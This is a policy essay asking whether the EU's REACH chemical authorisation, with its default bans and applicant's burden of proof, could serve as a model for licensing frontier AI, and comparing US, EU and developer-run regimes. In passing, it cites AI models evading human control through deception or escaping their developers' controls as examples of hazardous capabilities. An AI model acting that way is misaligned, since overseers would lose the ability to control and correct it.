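# Licensing dangerous AI capabilities: what REACH chemical authorisation teaches about default bans and applicants' proof of safety

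## What a default ban with applicant's proof means

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). Its authorisation rules cover the chemicals that worry regulators most. Once the European Commission puts such a chemical on a legal list, companies may not use it, or sell it for use, after a set date unless they have permission or an exemption applies. Permission covers a described use for a limited time, and the company applying must show why it should be granted.

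Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed broadly similar rules for AI, which would forbid release, and in some versions training, until the developer has shown that the risk is acceptable. REACH authorisation is a working example of such a rule and has handled applications for years. Could the same procedure govern access to AI capabilities that might cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems without human help?

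### Two defaults and three burdens

Any rule about a possibly dangerous product has to settle whether companies may sell it while nobody knows how dangerous it is. Under the default "allowed until shown dangerous", they may, and anyone who wants to stop them has to prove that the product is dangerous. Under "banned until shown acceptable", selling it is unlawful from the start unless the seller proves that it qualifies for an exception.

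EU law contains both default bans and default permissions. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is a guide to when governments may act on a possible danger before the science is settled. Lawmakers treat drugs, pesticides and food additives as "hazardous until proven otherwise" by requiring approval before sale. Where no such procedure exists, a user, a consumer association or a public authority may have to show the danger. The Commission did not want to make the reversed burden of proof a general rule and preferred to decide case by case. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's public summary of the document, leaves proof of danger to consumers and their associations "in most cases".

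"Acceptable" is a weaker standard than "safe". Under REACH, the Commission can permit a use that everyone agrees is risky if its benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Reversing "the burden of proof" can mean moving any of three burdens, together or separately. The first is to produce the evidence, which means running the tests, paying for them and handing over the results. The second is to persuade the decision-maker that the evidence meets the legal standard. The third is to bear the consequences if the answer is still unclear. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, a reference page that quotes Black's Law Dictionary, distinguishes the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. The dictionary's definition also covers who loses when the answer is "simply too difficult to find". In a trial, the second and third burdens largely coincide, since the party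 that fails to persuade loses. In regulation, they can fall on different parties. An authority may order a company to run tests but let it keep selling until the results are convincing, so the company produces the evidence while the public bears the risk while the answer is unclear.

An applicant for REACH authorisation must produce the evidence, argue the case and bear the risk of any remaining doubt. An EU court addressed doubt in a dispute over safer alternatives to lead chromate pigments. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) quotes the ruling that an applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof" if it remains uncertain whether alternatives exist. *Translating the judgment on lead chromate authorisation into action*, by the campaign group ClientEarth, concludes from the same judgment that the applicant "bears the risk" of a question nobody can settle. An AI law could make developers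 produce the evidence and argue the case, and still work much like the permissive default if officials gave them the benefit of every doubt.

### Why the EU created authorisation, and how REACH works

Before REACH, a company's duty to test a chemical depended on when the chemical came onto the European market. Substances introduced after September 1981 needed testing once sales passed 10 kilograms. The 100,106 substances already on sale were exempt, although they made up more than 99 per cent of the total volume. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that led to REACH, reports that authorities had picked some 140 of these older substances for full risk assessment and had finished assessing only a few.

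Authorities could demand further tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which was hard to do without test results. Companies also benefited from delaying an assessment, because they could keep selling the substance in the meantime. The Commission complained that industry had usually supplied data when the data helped to avoid a restriction. About 70 per cent of the new substances that were systematically tested turned out to be dangerous, so there was little reason to think the old ones were harmless.

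REACH has four processes. In registration, companies file a structured dossier of evidence on each substance they make or import above one tonne a year. In evaluation, ECHA and the member states check the dossiers and can ask for more. In restriction, the authorities make the case for a rule that binds everyone, from a condition on use to a total ban. The fourth process, authorisation, had no equivalent in earlier chemicals law, according to Wirth, Reihlen and colleagues (2021) in *Assessment of the Authorisation Process under REACH*, a study for the German Environment Agency. In 2001 the Commission expected about 1,400 substances to need authorisation, some 5 per cent of those it expected companies to register.

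The three burdens fall differently at each point:

| Step | Who produces the evidence | Who must persuade | Who bears remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering a substance | Manufacturer or importer | Nobody: a registered substance may circulate | The public |
| Restricting a substance | A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request | The authorities | Mostly the public, since use goes on |
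| Listing a substance for authorisation | A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request | The authorities | Mostly the public, since use goes on |
| Authorising a use | The applicant | The applicant | The applicant |

Before the ban applies to a chemical, the authorities must identify it as a substance of very high concern, for example because it causes cancer, or because it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. No chemical falls under the ban merely because nobody has studied it. An AI regime on this pattern would likewise need someone to identify the hazardous capability first.

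Authorisation under Article 55 of REACH is meant both to control the risks of these substances properly and to replace them progressively with suitable alternatives where those are economically and technically viable. These aims can conflict, because a factory that captures nearly all its fumes controls the risk well but then has less reason to switch. Wirth and colleagues treat phase-out as the ultimate goal and risk reduction as the fallback where phase-out is not feasible. On that reading, an authorisation is a time-limited exception to a phase-out and only weak evidence that a use is safe.

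Suppose a factory cleans metal parts with a solvent that causes cancer. A member state writes up the evidence of the hazard. If the other member states agree, ECHA adds the solvent to the Candidate List, the official list of substances of very high concern. ECHA may later recommend it as a priority, and the Commission then puts it on the Authorisation List with a sunset date, after which use without authorisation is unlawful. To be sure it can keep using the solvent while it waits for a decision, the factory must apply by an earlier deadline, the latest application date. It can also rely on its supplier's authorisation. REACHReady's *The "A" of REACH* (2023), a short guide for industry, explains that manufacturers, importers and users may apply, but firms that only store and resell a chemical may not.

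Two ECHA committees then give opinions. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) looks at the danger and the safeguards, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) looks at the benefits of the use and the alternatives to it. The Commission decides, after a procedure that involves the member states, and national authorities enforce the decision. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the regulation, the European Union explained that ECHA's opinions would provide a harmonised assessment of applications, while the final decision needed a wider look at its effects in the member states. If the factory gets permission, it must submit fresh evidence to keep it beyond a set review period.

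### Frontier models and hazardous capabilities

A general-purpose AI model learns from very large amounts of text and other data, and people can then adapt it to tasks its developer never listed. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, causing catastrophic harm by cyberattack, and evading human control through deception. Such a capability is a hazard in the sense used in chemistry, meaning that it has the potential to do severe harm, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. It may also be useful. For example, Anderljung and colleagues thought that automated discovery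 of software flaws might help defenders more than attackers, if defenders managed to patch the flaws first. Permitting particular uses might keep some of this benefit, which a total ban would lose.

They gave three reasons for regulating these models in particular. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers can miss them. A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use. The third reason is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for its weights, the trained parameters that make the model work. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against the terms of access.

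In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models then available had capabilities this severe, but this is less clear for newer models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed the developers' own capability thresholds. Companies set these thresholds in their own safety frameworks, which require particular safeguards when a model reaches a given level. Under such a voluntary framework, the developer decides what follows from its own uncertainty, whereas under a rule like the one in the lead chromate case, that uncertainty would count against its application.

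*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also objects that the frameworks, and the laws triggered by computing power, set duties for developers but leave largely open who downstream may obtain a capability. A REACH authorisation at least addresses that question by naming its holder and the permitted use.

### Early proposals for licensing AI

Proposals to license consequential software predate the current AI models. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) cite several forerunners, including Andrew Tutt's 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms", named after the US drug regulator, and a call by Germany's Data Ethics Commission for official licensing of high-risk algorithmic systems.

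The comparison with chemicals came from a blog post, Dodds's *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020). Dodds borrowed the registration half of REACH, with its principle of "no data no market" and its forums where companies registering the same substance share test data and split the cost. Companies would register their systems for well-defined applications such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, test them by agreed protocols and document their safety. Dodds offered this as a thought experiment and did not claim to have researched it well. The post leaves out authorisation, and the closest it comes is a remark that people may simply want to ban some applications.

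Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) wrote in *From Transparency to Justification* that policymakers presume a company's AI is legal and investigate only on suspicion. They proposed "unlawfulness by default" instead. In the published article of 2023, a developer would have to show that a high-risk system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before selling it.

Malgieri and Pasquale draw one of their arguments from Italy, where the data protection authority acted early in 2023 against the companion chatbot Replika and then against ChatGPT. Many users had already come to rely on the systems and were distressed to lose them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were justified, but argue that a check before release would have spared the authority a choice between two harms. They were concerned with areas such as employment, policing and credit, so their list of requirements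 fits weapons or cyberattack poorly, though the legal default carries over more easily.

Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, distinguished two kinds of licence for frontier models. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a model widely, and would keep it by meeting safety standards. A development licence would come earlier and could require, for instance, good security against theft. They doubted that deployment licences would be enough. Thieves can take a model before its release. Developers also let their own staff and paid testers use unreleased models, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And some companies may never release a model, preferring to sell what it produces.

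Under this distinction, REACH authorisation is a deployment licence. Article 56 forbids companies to supply or use a listed substance without permission, but it does not ban making one, and it exempts scientific research. Only a REACH restriction can limit manufacture. This gap may be tolerable for a solvent in a locked store, but it is harder to accept for a model that outsiders can copy, or that its developer can use, before anyone has applied to sell access to it.

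Later proposals have moved towards oversight that starts before development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and in time may need approval before they begin. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes what it calls approval regulation, under which developers would also start on their safety case before development.

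Supporters of a default prohibition hold that developers should justify their systems in advance, because regulators cannot catch up afterwards and some harms are too serious for compensation. The main objection in principle dates back to the REACH white paper. *CEFIC supports objectives of the white paper on the EU Chemicals Policy* records the European chemical industry's protest that authorisation would rest on "the intrinsic properties of chemicals rather than on the real risks". A toxic substance in a sealed system may hurt nobody, and the same could hold for a dangerous capability behind good safeguards. REACH partly answers this objection by letting applicants bring evidence about actual exposure, but they have to pay for that evidence and wait under a ban or the threat of one. Anderljung and colleagues take a middle position. They would license only the highest-risk activities, where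 evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. Even people who accept that condition can doubt whether officials would decide quickly enough, or whether anyone could enforce a ban on something as easy to copy as LLaMA's weights.

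## What permission a frontier model needs today

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on such models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties leave the decision to release with the developer. Yet in June 2026 the federal government made one company withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold a model back from the public. Several bills would change the law, to very different degrees.

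### The June order and what followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under its third section, as Reddy describes it in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies first build a classified set of tests to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. They then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model falls within the scheme. If it does, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer who never asks does not violate it.

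Ten days later the Commerce Department acted under a different body of law, export controls, which limit what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable on 9 June. On 12 June it took its two most powerful models off the market, so Americans lost access too. Both models returned on 1 July.

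Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. OpenAI limited the release at officials' request, and there are no reports that they used an export order this time.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

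Is this a licensing system, as Lawfare and others call it? The case for the label rests on what companies can now expect.

After June, a developer with a very capable model had reason to think that releasing it without the government's agreement might end in a forced withdrawal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval regime, and cited both episodes as proof. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises a rival suspicion, that officials were not much alarmed by the model and wanted to hurt Anthropic, with which they had been feuding over military use. The GPT-5.6 delay weakens that explanation, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from it that Anthropic had not been singled out.

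The disclaimer is still accurate about the order itself. Commerce's power over Anthropic came from export law, and OpenAI agreed to a request. Two cases in one month are also weak evidence of a settled system. "De facto licensing" accurately describes the government's ability to stop a release, but a licence in the REACH sense also needs a legal default, an application and a decision against a known standard. The American practice has none of these in public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* places the order in a pattern of broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking, and Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy".

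This can be harder for a company than a formal ban. A REACH applicant knows which substances are on the list and what its dossier must show, whereas an AI developer suffers the effects of official doubt, as Anthropic did for 19 days, without knowing what evidence would resolve it. There is a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but it does not justify keeping the decision-maker, the deadline or the standard secret.

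### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on what a developer may do before the government reaches a decision.

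Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that would prohibit release by default, so a developer of an advanced model would need approval first. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would carry out the evaluations. Schiff had already argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The developer would have to make the case for approval, though how much doubt the regulator could accept would depend on the approval standard.

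Under a plain approval rule, a model stays off the market if the regulator does not answer. Legislators can reverse that with a clause that treats silence as consent. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law has a provision close to this, under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could ship if it missed its deadline. The safeguard would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Hashim and colleagues report neither a deadline nor an expiry date for approvals under MONITOR. Without an expiry date, an approval would rest indefinitely on tests from before release.

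The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, because Maloy is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including deployment to the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

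This is a conditional ban, under which a developer may release a model only if it meets the standards and the Secretary does not intervene. The developer therefore has to prove that the model meets the standards, and the government has to prove any further danger. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. Whether a developer may release a model if the government doesn't respond depends on whether it must wait for the evaluators to finish, which neither the sponsors' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues settles. Developers would hold no licence under this design, so they would have nothing to renew, but the standards could tighten over time.

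The draft goes further than REACH authorisation in two respects. It covers models that a company uses but has not released. It would also let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a rule resembles a REACH restriction more than an authorisation, because the authority sets a limit and nobody applies for an exception. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would start almost at once.

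Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. The first version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan's support, reused the central parts of a larger bill, GAAIA. The Institute for Law & AI had advised against passing GAAIA as it stood, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption (the overriding of state law) and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July bill "a visibility bill at heart" and says it kept transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency power and a narrower preemption clause.

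That version did include a licensing requirement, but for the auditors. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would license and oversee the verification organisations. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the office responsible for all this work in a single line of its definitions.

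Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision drops the preemption of stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Release would remain lawful by default, so developers could release a model if the regulator did nothing, and they would hold no permission that could expire. Developers would supply evidence through independent verification, but the government would have to justify blocking a release.

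In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories set out a minimum for any federal law: binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluation, and room for states to go further (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI draft comes closest to meeting that minimum, and the revised FRONTIER Act falls short on standards. The letter does not ask for licensing. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty in any of the three bills to consider a less hazardous way of doing the same job, although under REACH the existence of a suitable alternative can decide an application.

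### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would put nearly every burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result.

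Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court for the block and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. Uncertainty would therefore count against the government, whereas in the lead chromate case it counted against the applicant.

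Critics also attack the draft's auditing rules, under which evaluators could certify themselves and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would also override state frontier AI laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably make a blocking order harder to get than it is now. But Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research that the July FRONTIER Act lacked.

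An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

The June withdrawal helps to explain the draft, because a company that has lost its main products to an unexplained order has good reason to want a judge and a written test. But a court can review a licensing decision without requiring the government to prove imminent catastrophe. REACH applicants can take the Commission to court, for example, and they still carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft combines protection against arbitrary officials with a presumption in favour of release, but a legislator could adopt the first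 without the second.

### What the EU asks

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a developer can sell a frontier model without prior authorisation but must meet conditions. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. One provision resembles REACH. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power, and the Commission rejects the argument if the evidence falls short. But a developer that loses this argument only remains subject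 to the extra duties. It can still sell the model, and doesn't have to wait for the decision to do so. The Commission can later demand fixes, impose fines, or require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but it has to find the grounds for doing so.

### Permission from the developer

AI companies now run the most developed permission systems for hazardous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The review partly supported Anthropic's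 judgement of the hazard, but the company had not needed any outside agreement to impose the restriction.

Anthropic has since turned the restriction into a standing division between two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

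This is closer to REACH than anything in American law. Access to the hazardous version is closed by default, the customer applies, and permission goes to a particular organisation in a particular field. It also shows that a developer can separate uses of one model, much as REACH permits one use of a solvent and forbids another. The arrangement lacks independence, however, because the company that decides on applications earns money from granting them and can change the criteria when it likes. A rejected applicant cannot appeal to a public authority, and a rival developer may offer the same capability without vetting.

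The release of GPT-5.6 combined the two kinds of control, since government officials vetted the recipients of a private company's product. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, although Congress has passed none of the bills that would write such a system into law.

The table compares these arrangements with REACH. "By design" marks entries where a bill's treatment of silence follows from its structure rather than from a reported clause.

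| Regime | Release or use banned by default? | Who must persuade? | Who decides? | If the decision-maker is silent | Does permission expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH authorisation | Yes, for listed substances | Applicant | European Commission | Use continues if the application was timely | Yes, without a review report |
| US practice | No | No published rule | Executive branch | Release is lawful | No published rule |
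| MONITOR Act | Yes | Developer | Commerce regulator | Release waits, by design | No term reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Only below federal standards | Developer on standards, government on further danger | Commerce Secretary | Unsettled | No licence to expire |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No | Government | Commerce regulator | Release goes ahead, by design | No licence to expire |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Government | Federal court | Release goes ahead, by design | No licence to expire |
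| EU AI Act | No | Commission, to restrict a model | European Commission | Release is lawful | No licence to expire |
| Anthropic's vetted access | Yes, by company policy | Customer | Anthropic | No access | No term reported |

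## Deciding what goes on the prohibited list

Companies must supply safety data when they register a chemical under REACH, but they do not have to make a case for permission to use it unless the authorities put it on the Authorisation List. To list a chemical, the authorities first identify it as a substance of very high concern and later, in a separate decision, select it from the substances with that status.

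### Proving the hazard

Article 57 sets out the hazards that can put a chemical on the list. A chemical can qualify if it causes cancer, causes heritable genetic damage or harms reproduction, and the evidence is strong enough for one of the EU's two highest categories. It can also qualify if it persists in the environment, builds up in living things and is toxic. A chemical that is very persistent and builds up very strongly can qualify without proof that it is toxic. Article 57(f) adds a more open category for substances of "equivalent level of concern", such as some hormone disruptors.

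These criteria are all based on hazard, regardless of how many people come into contact with the chemical or how well factories contain it. Risk, which also depends on exposure, matters when a company asks for permission.

Article 59 sets the procedure. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, writes a dossier on the hazard, and ECHA invites comments for 45 days. If nobody comments, the substance goes straight onto the Candidate List. Otherwise, a committee of the member states has 30 days to reach a unanimous decision. If it can't, the Commission drafts a proposal and decides with a second committee of member states. By February 2026 the Candidate List had 253 entries, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026).

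Wirth and colleagues examined ten of these identifications. The procedure mostly ran on time, typically taking six to ten months from the first announcement to the decision, but the work involved varied much more. If the EU had already classified a chemical as a carcinogen, the dossier could cite the classification, although officials had done the hard work earlier. PFOA, a fluorinated chemical, failed the numerical test for building up in organisms, so the authorities had to argue from other evidence that it accumulates along food chains. The member states agreed that HDDA causes skin allergies but split over whether the effect was irreversible and serious enough to count as an equivalent concern.

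The authorities carry the burden of proof throughout this step. The companies that registered UV-328, a light stabiliser for plastics, had concluded in their dossier that it did not meet the persistence criteria, and the authorities had to show that it did. The authorities have even less information on substances that companies need not register, such as polymers and anything made or imported below one tonne a year. They must then search the scientific literature or produce the data themselves.

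Officials usually knew far more about a chemical's hazards than about its uses. Wirth and colleagues identify a lack of information on uses, alternatives and economic effects as the main cause of the authorities' workload across the whole authorisation process. Registration dossiers describe uses, but often too vaguely to help, and officials had no procedure for demanding more detail before an application arrived. When a listing seemed likely, some companies volunteered more details of their uses, but they sent them to the consultation on hazard, where such details could not affect the outcome.

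This ignorance also makes the results hard to interpret. Companies had filed few or no applications for 22 of the 54 substances then on the Authorisation List. Wirth and colleagues could not tell whether the coming ban had persuaded companies to switch or whether hardly anyone in Europe had been using those chemicals. An AI authority could avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring developers to report who uses a capability, and for what, before the authority starts work on a listing.

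### Choosing from the candidates

ECHA must recommend substances for the Authorisation List at least every second year. Under Article 58(3), it must normally give priority to substances that persist and build up, have widely dispersed uses, or sell in high volumes. ECHA's *Prioritisation of substances of very high concern (SVHCs)* (2014) gives a substance up to 15 points on each criterion. The table applies this scheme to melamine, a chemical used in resins, foams and coatings, using the scores ECHA published in February 2024.

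| Criterion | Points available | Melamine |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent properties | 1 for carcinogens and most others; 7 for hormone disruptors; 13 for substances that persist and build up; 15 if these have a further listed hazard | 13 |
| Yearly volume | 3 below 10 tonnes; 6 from 10; 9 from 100; 12 from 1,000; 15 from 10,000 | 15 |
| Dispersed use | 5 for industrial sites; 10 for professionals such as tradespeople; 15 for consumers; adjustments in between | 12 |
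| Total | 45 | 40 |

Melamine entered the Candidate List under Article 57(f) because it is toxic, lasts a long time and travels far in water. ECHA treats that combination like persistence and build-up in living things, so it gave melamine 13 points. It added 10 points for dispersed use because professionals apply coatings that contain melamine, and two more because the chemical may escape from plastic, textile and wooden goods.

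The volume score is the weakest of the three. Authorisation does not cover some uses, such as turning a chemical into another one, and the registrations did not show how much melamine went into them. Industry put the share at 95 per cent, but ECHA still estimated that more than 10,000 tonnes a year remained in uses that authorisation covers. Melamine would have scored 37 if it had been placed one volume band lower, still above the next substance in the ranking, at 34.

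When data are missing or poor, ECHA makes "realistic worst case assumptions", so a company gains nothing by leaving its registration vague. ECHA does not assess risk or look for alternatives at this stage, since that would shift work back from applicants to officials. It admits that the weights are a convention based on expert judgement, and they produce some odd results. For example, a carcinogen that does not persist gets only one point for its properties.

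ECHA considers more than the score. Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins had the highest score, 42, but ECHA held them back because a restriction under preparation would probably leave no uses to authorise. The solvent 1,4-dioxane and a lubricant additive both scored 32, but ECHA put forward the additive and postponed the solvent, again because of a planned restriction. ECHA also limits each round to the number of applications that it and the Commission can handle.

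ECHA published its draft list of five substances in February 2024. The final version, ECHA's *Recommendation of the European Chemicals Agency of 18 November 2025* (2025), came 21 months later and contained four. The Commission decides whether to add them to the Authorisation List. For melamine, ECHA proposed a latest application date 24 months after listing and a sunset date 18 months after that, so the ban would begin three and a half years after listing. ECHA staggered the application dates of the four substances over six months to spread its workload.

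The Chemical Industries Association's *Authorisation* notes that the name "latest application date" is misleading. A company may apply after that date, but it must stop using the chemical on the sunset date if the Commission has not yet decided. The ban does not cover finished goods made abroad with a listed chemical, so importers may still bring them in unless another rule forbids it.

ECHA did not recommend exempting any uses of the four substances, although companies had asked for some exemptions. The Commission can exempt a use only if other EU legislation already sets minimum requirements that properly control the risk. REACH itself contains some general exemptions, including for scientific research below one tonne a year, for pesticides and fuels covered by their own laws, and for mixtures that contain very little of the substance. For many substances the limit in mixtures is 0.1 per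 cent by weight. Wirth and colleagues note that these limits are not safe levels derived from toxicology.

### Near-substitutes

A ban on one chemical can push companies towards a close relative that is just as harmful, which regulators call regrettable substitution. Listing substances one at a time makes this more likely and creates a lot of work. Cadmium and eight of its compounds, for instance, are all carcinogenic, and the compounds do their damage by releasing the same cadmium ions. The Swedish authorities nevertheless had to submit a separate dossier for each, based largely on the same studies, and each went through its own consultation.

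The problem came up again when the European Commission decided to replace authorisation with a restriction for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. Its September 2023 request to ECHA also covered chromic acid, which forms from chromium trioxide, so switching between the two is easy. Seven months later, the Commission's *Amendment complementing the request of 27 September 2023* (2024) added nine more chromium compounds from the Authorisation List, because ECHA had found that most of them could replace chromium trioxide or each other. It also added barium chromate, which was not on the Authorisation List.

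The Commission grouped substances that shared the hazard and could also perform the same function. It left out three lead chromates. They belong to the same chemical family, but companies use them as pigments, so they could not replace the substances in the group.

The wider scope meant more work, and the Commission extended ECHA's deadline from 12 months to 18. In June 2024, ECHA's *Call for evidence and information on uses of certain hexavalent chromium substances* still listed the uses of three of the compounds among the main information gaps, although all three were already on the Authorisation List. The National Law Review reports that barium chromate stayed in the proposal ECHA published in 2025.

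### What an AI ban could attach to

A chemical has a fixed identity that a laboratory can check. AI has no such obvious unit to ban, so a ban could apply to a model, a use, a company or a capability.

The usual way to select models for regulation is by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute was already failing as a measure. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better the more time it gets. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Developers could also dispute whether to count failed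 training runs or the computing power used to generate training data, and could use the ambiguity to keep a model just under the threshold.

A rule about uses would regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected decisions such as hiring. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment for using a chatbot to draft a job advertisement. They add that users can hardly detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training. For cyberattacks, the difficulty is simpler, because breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime and people who intend to do it will not apply for permission.

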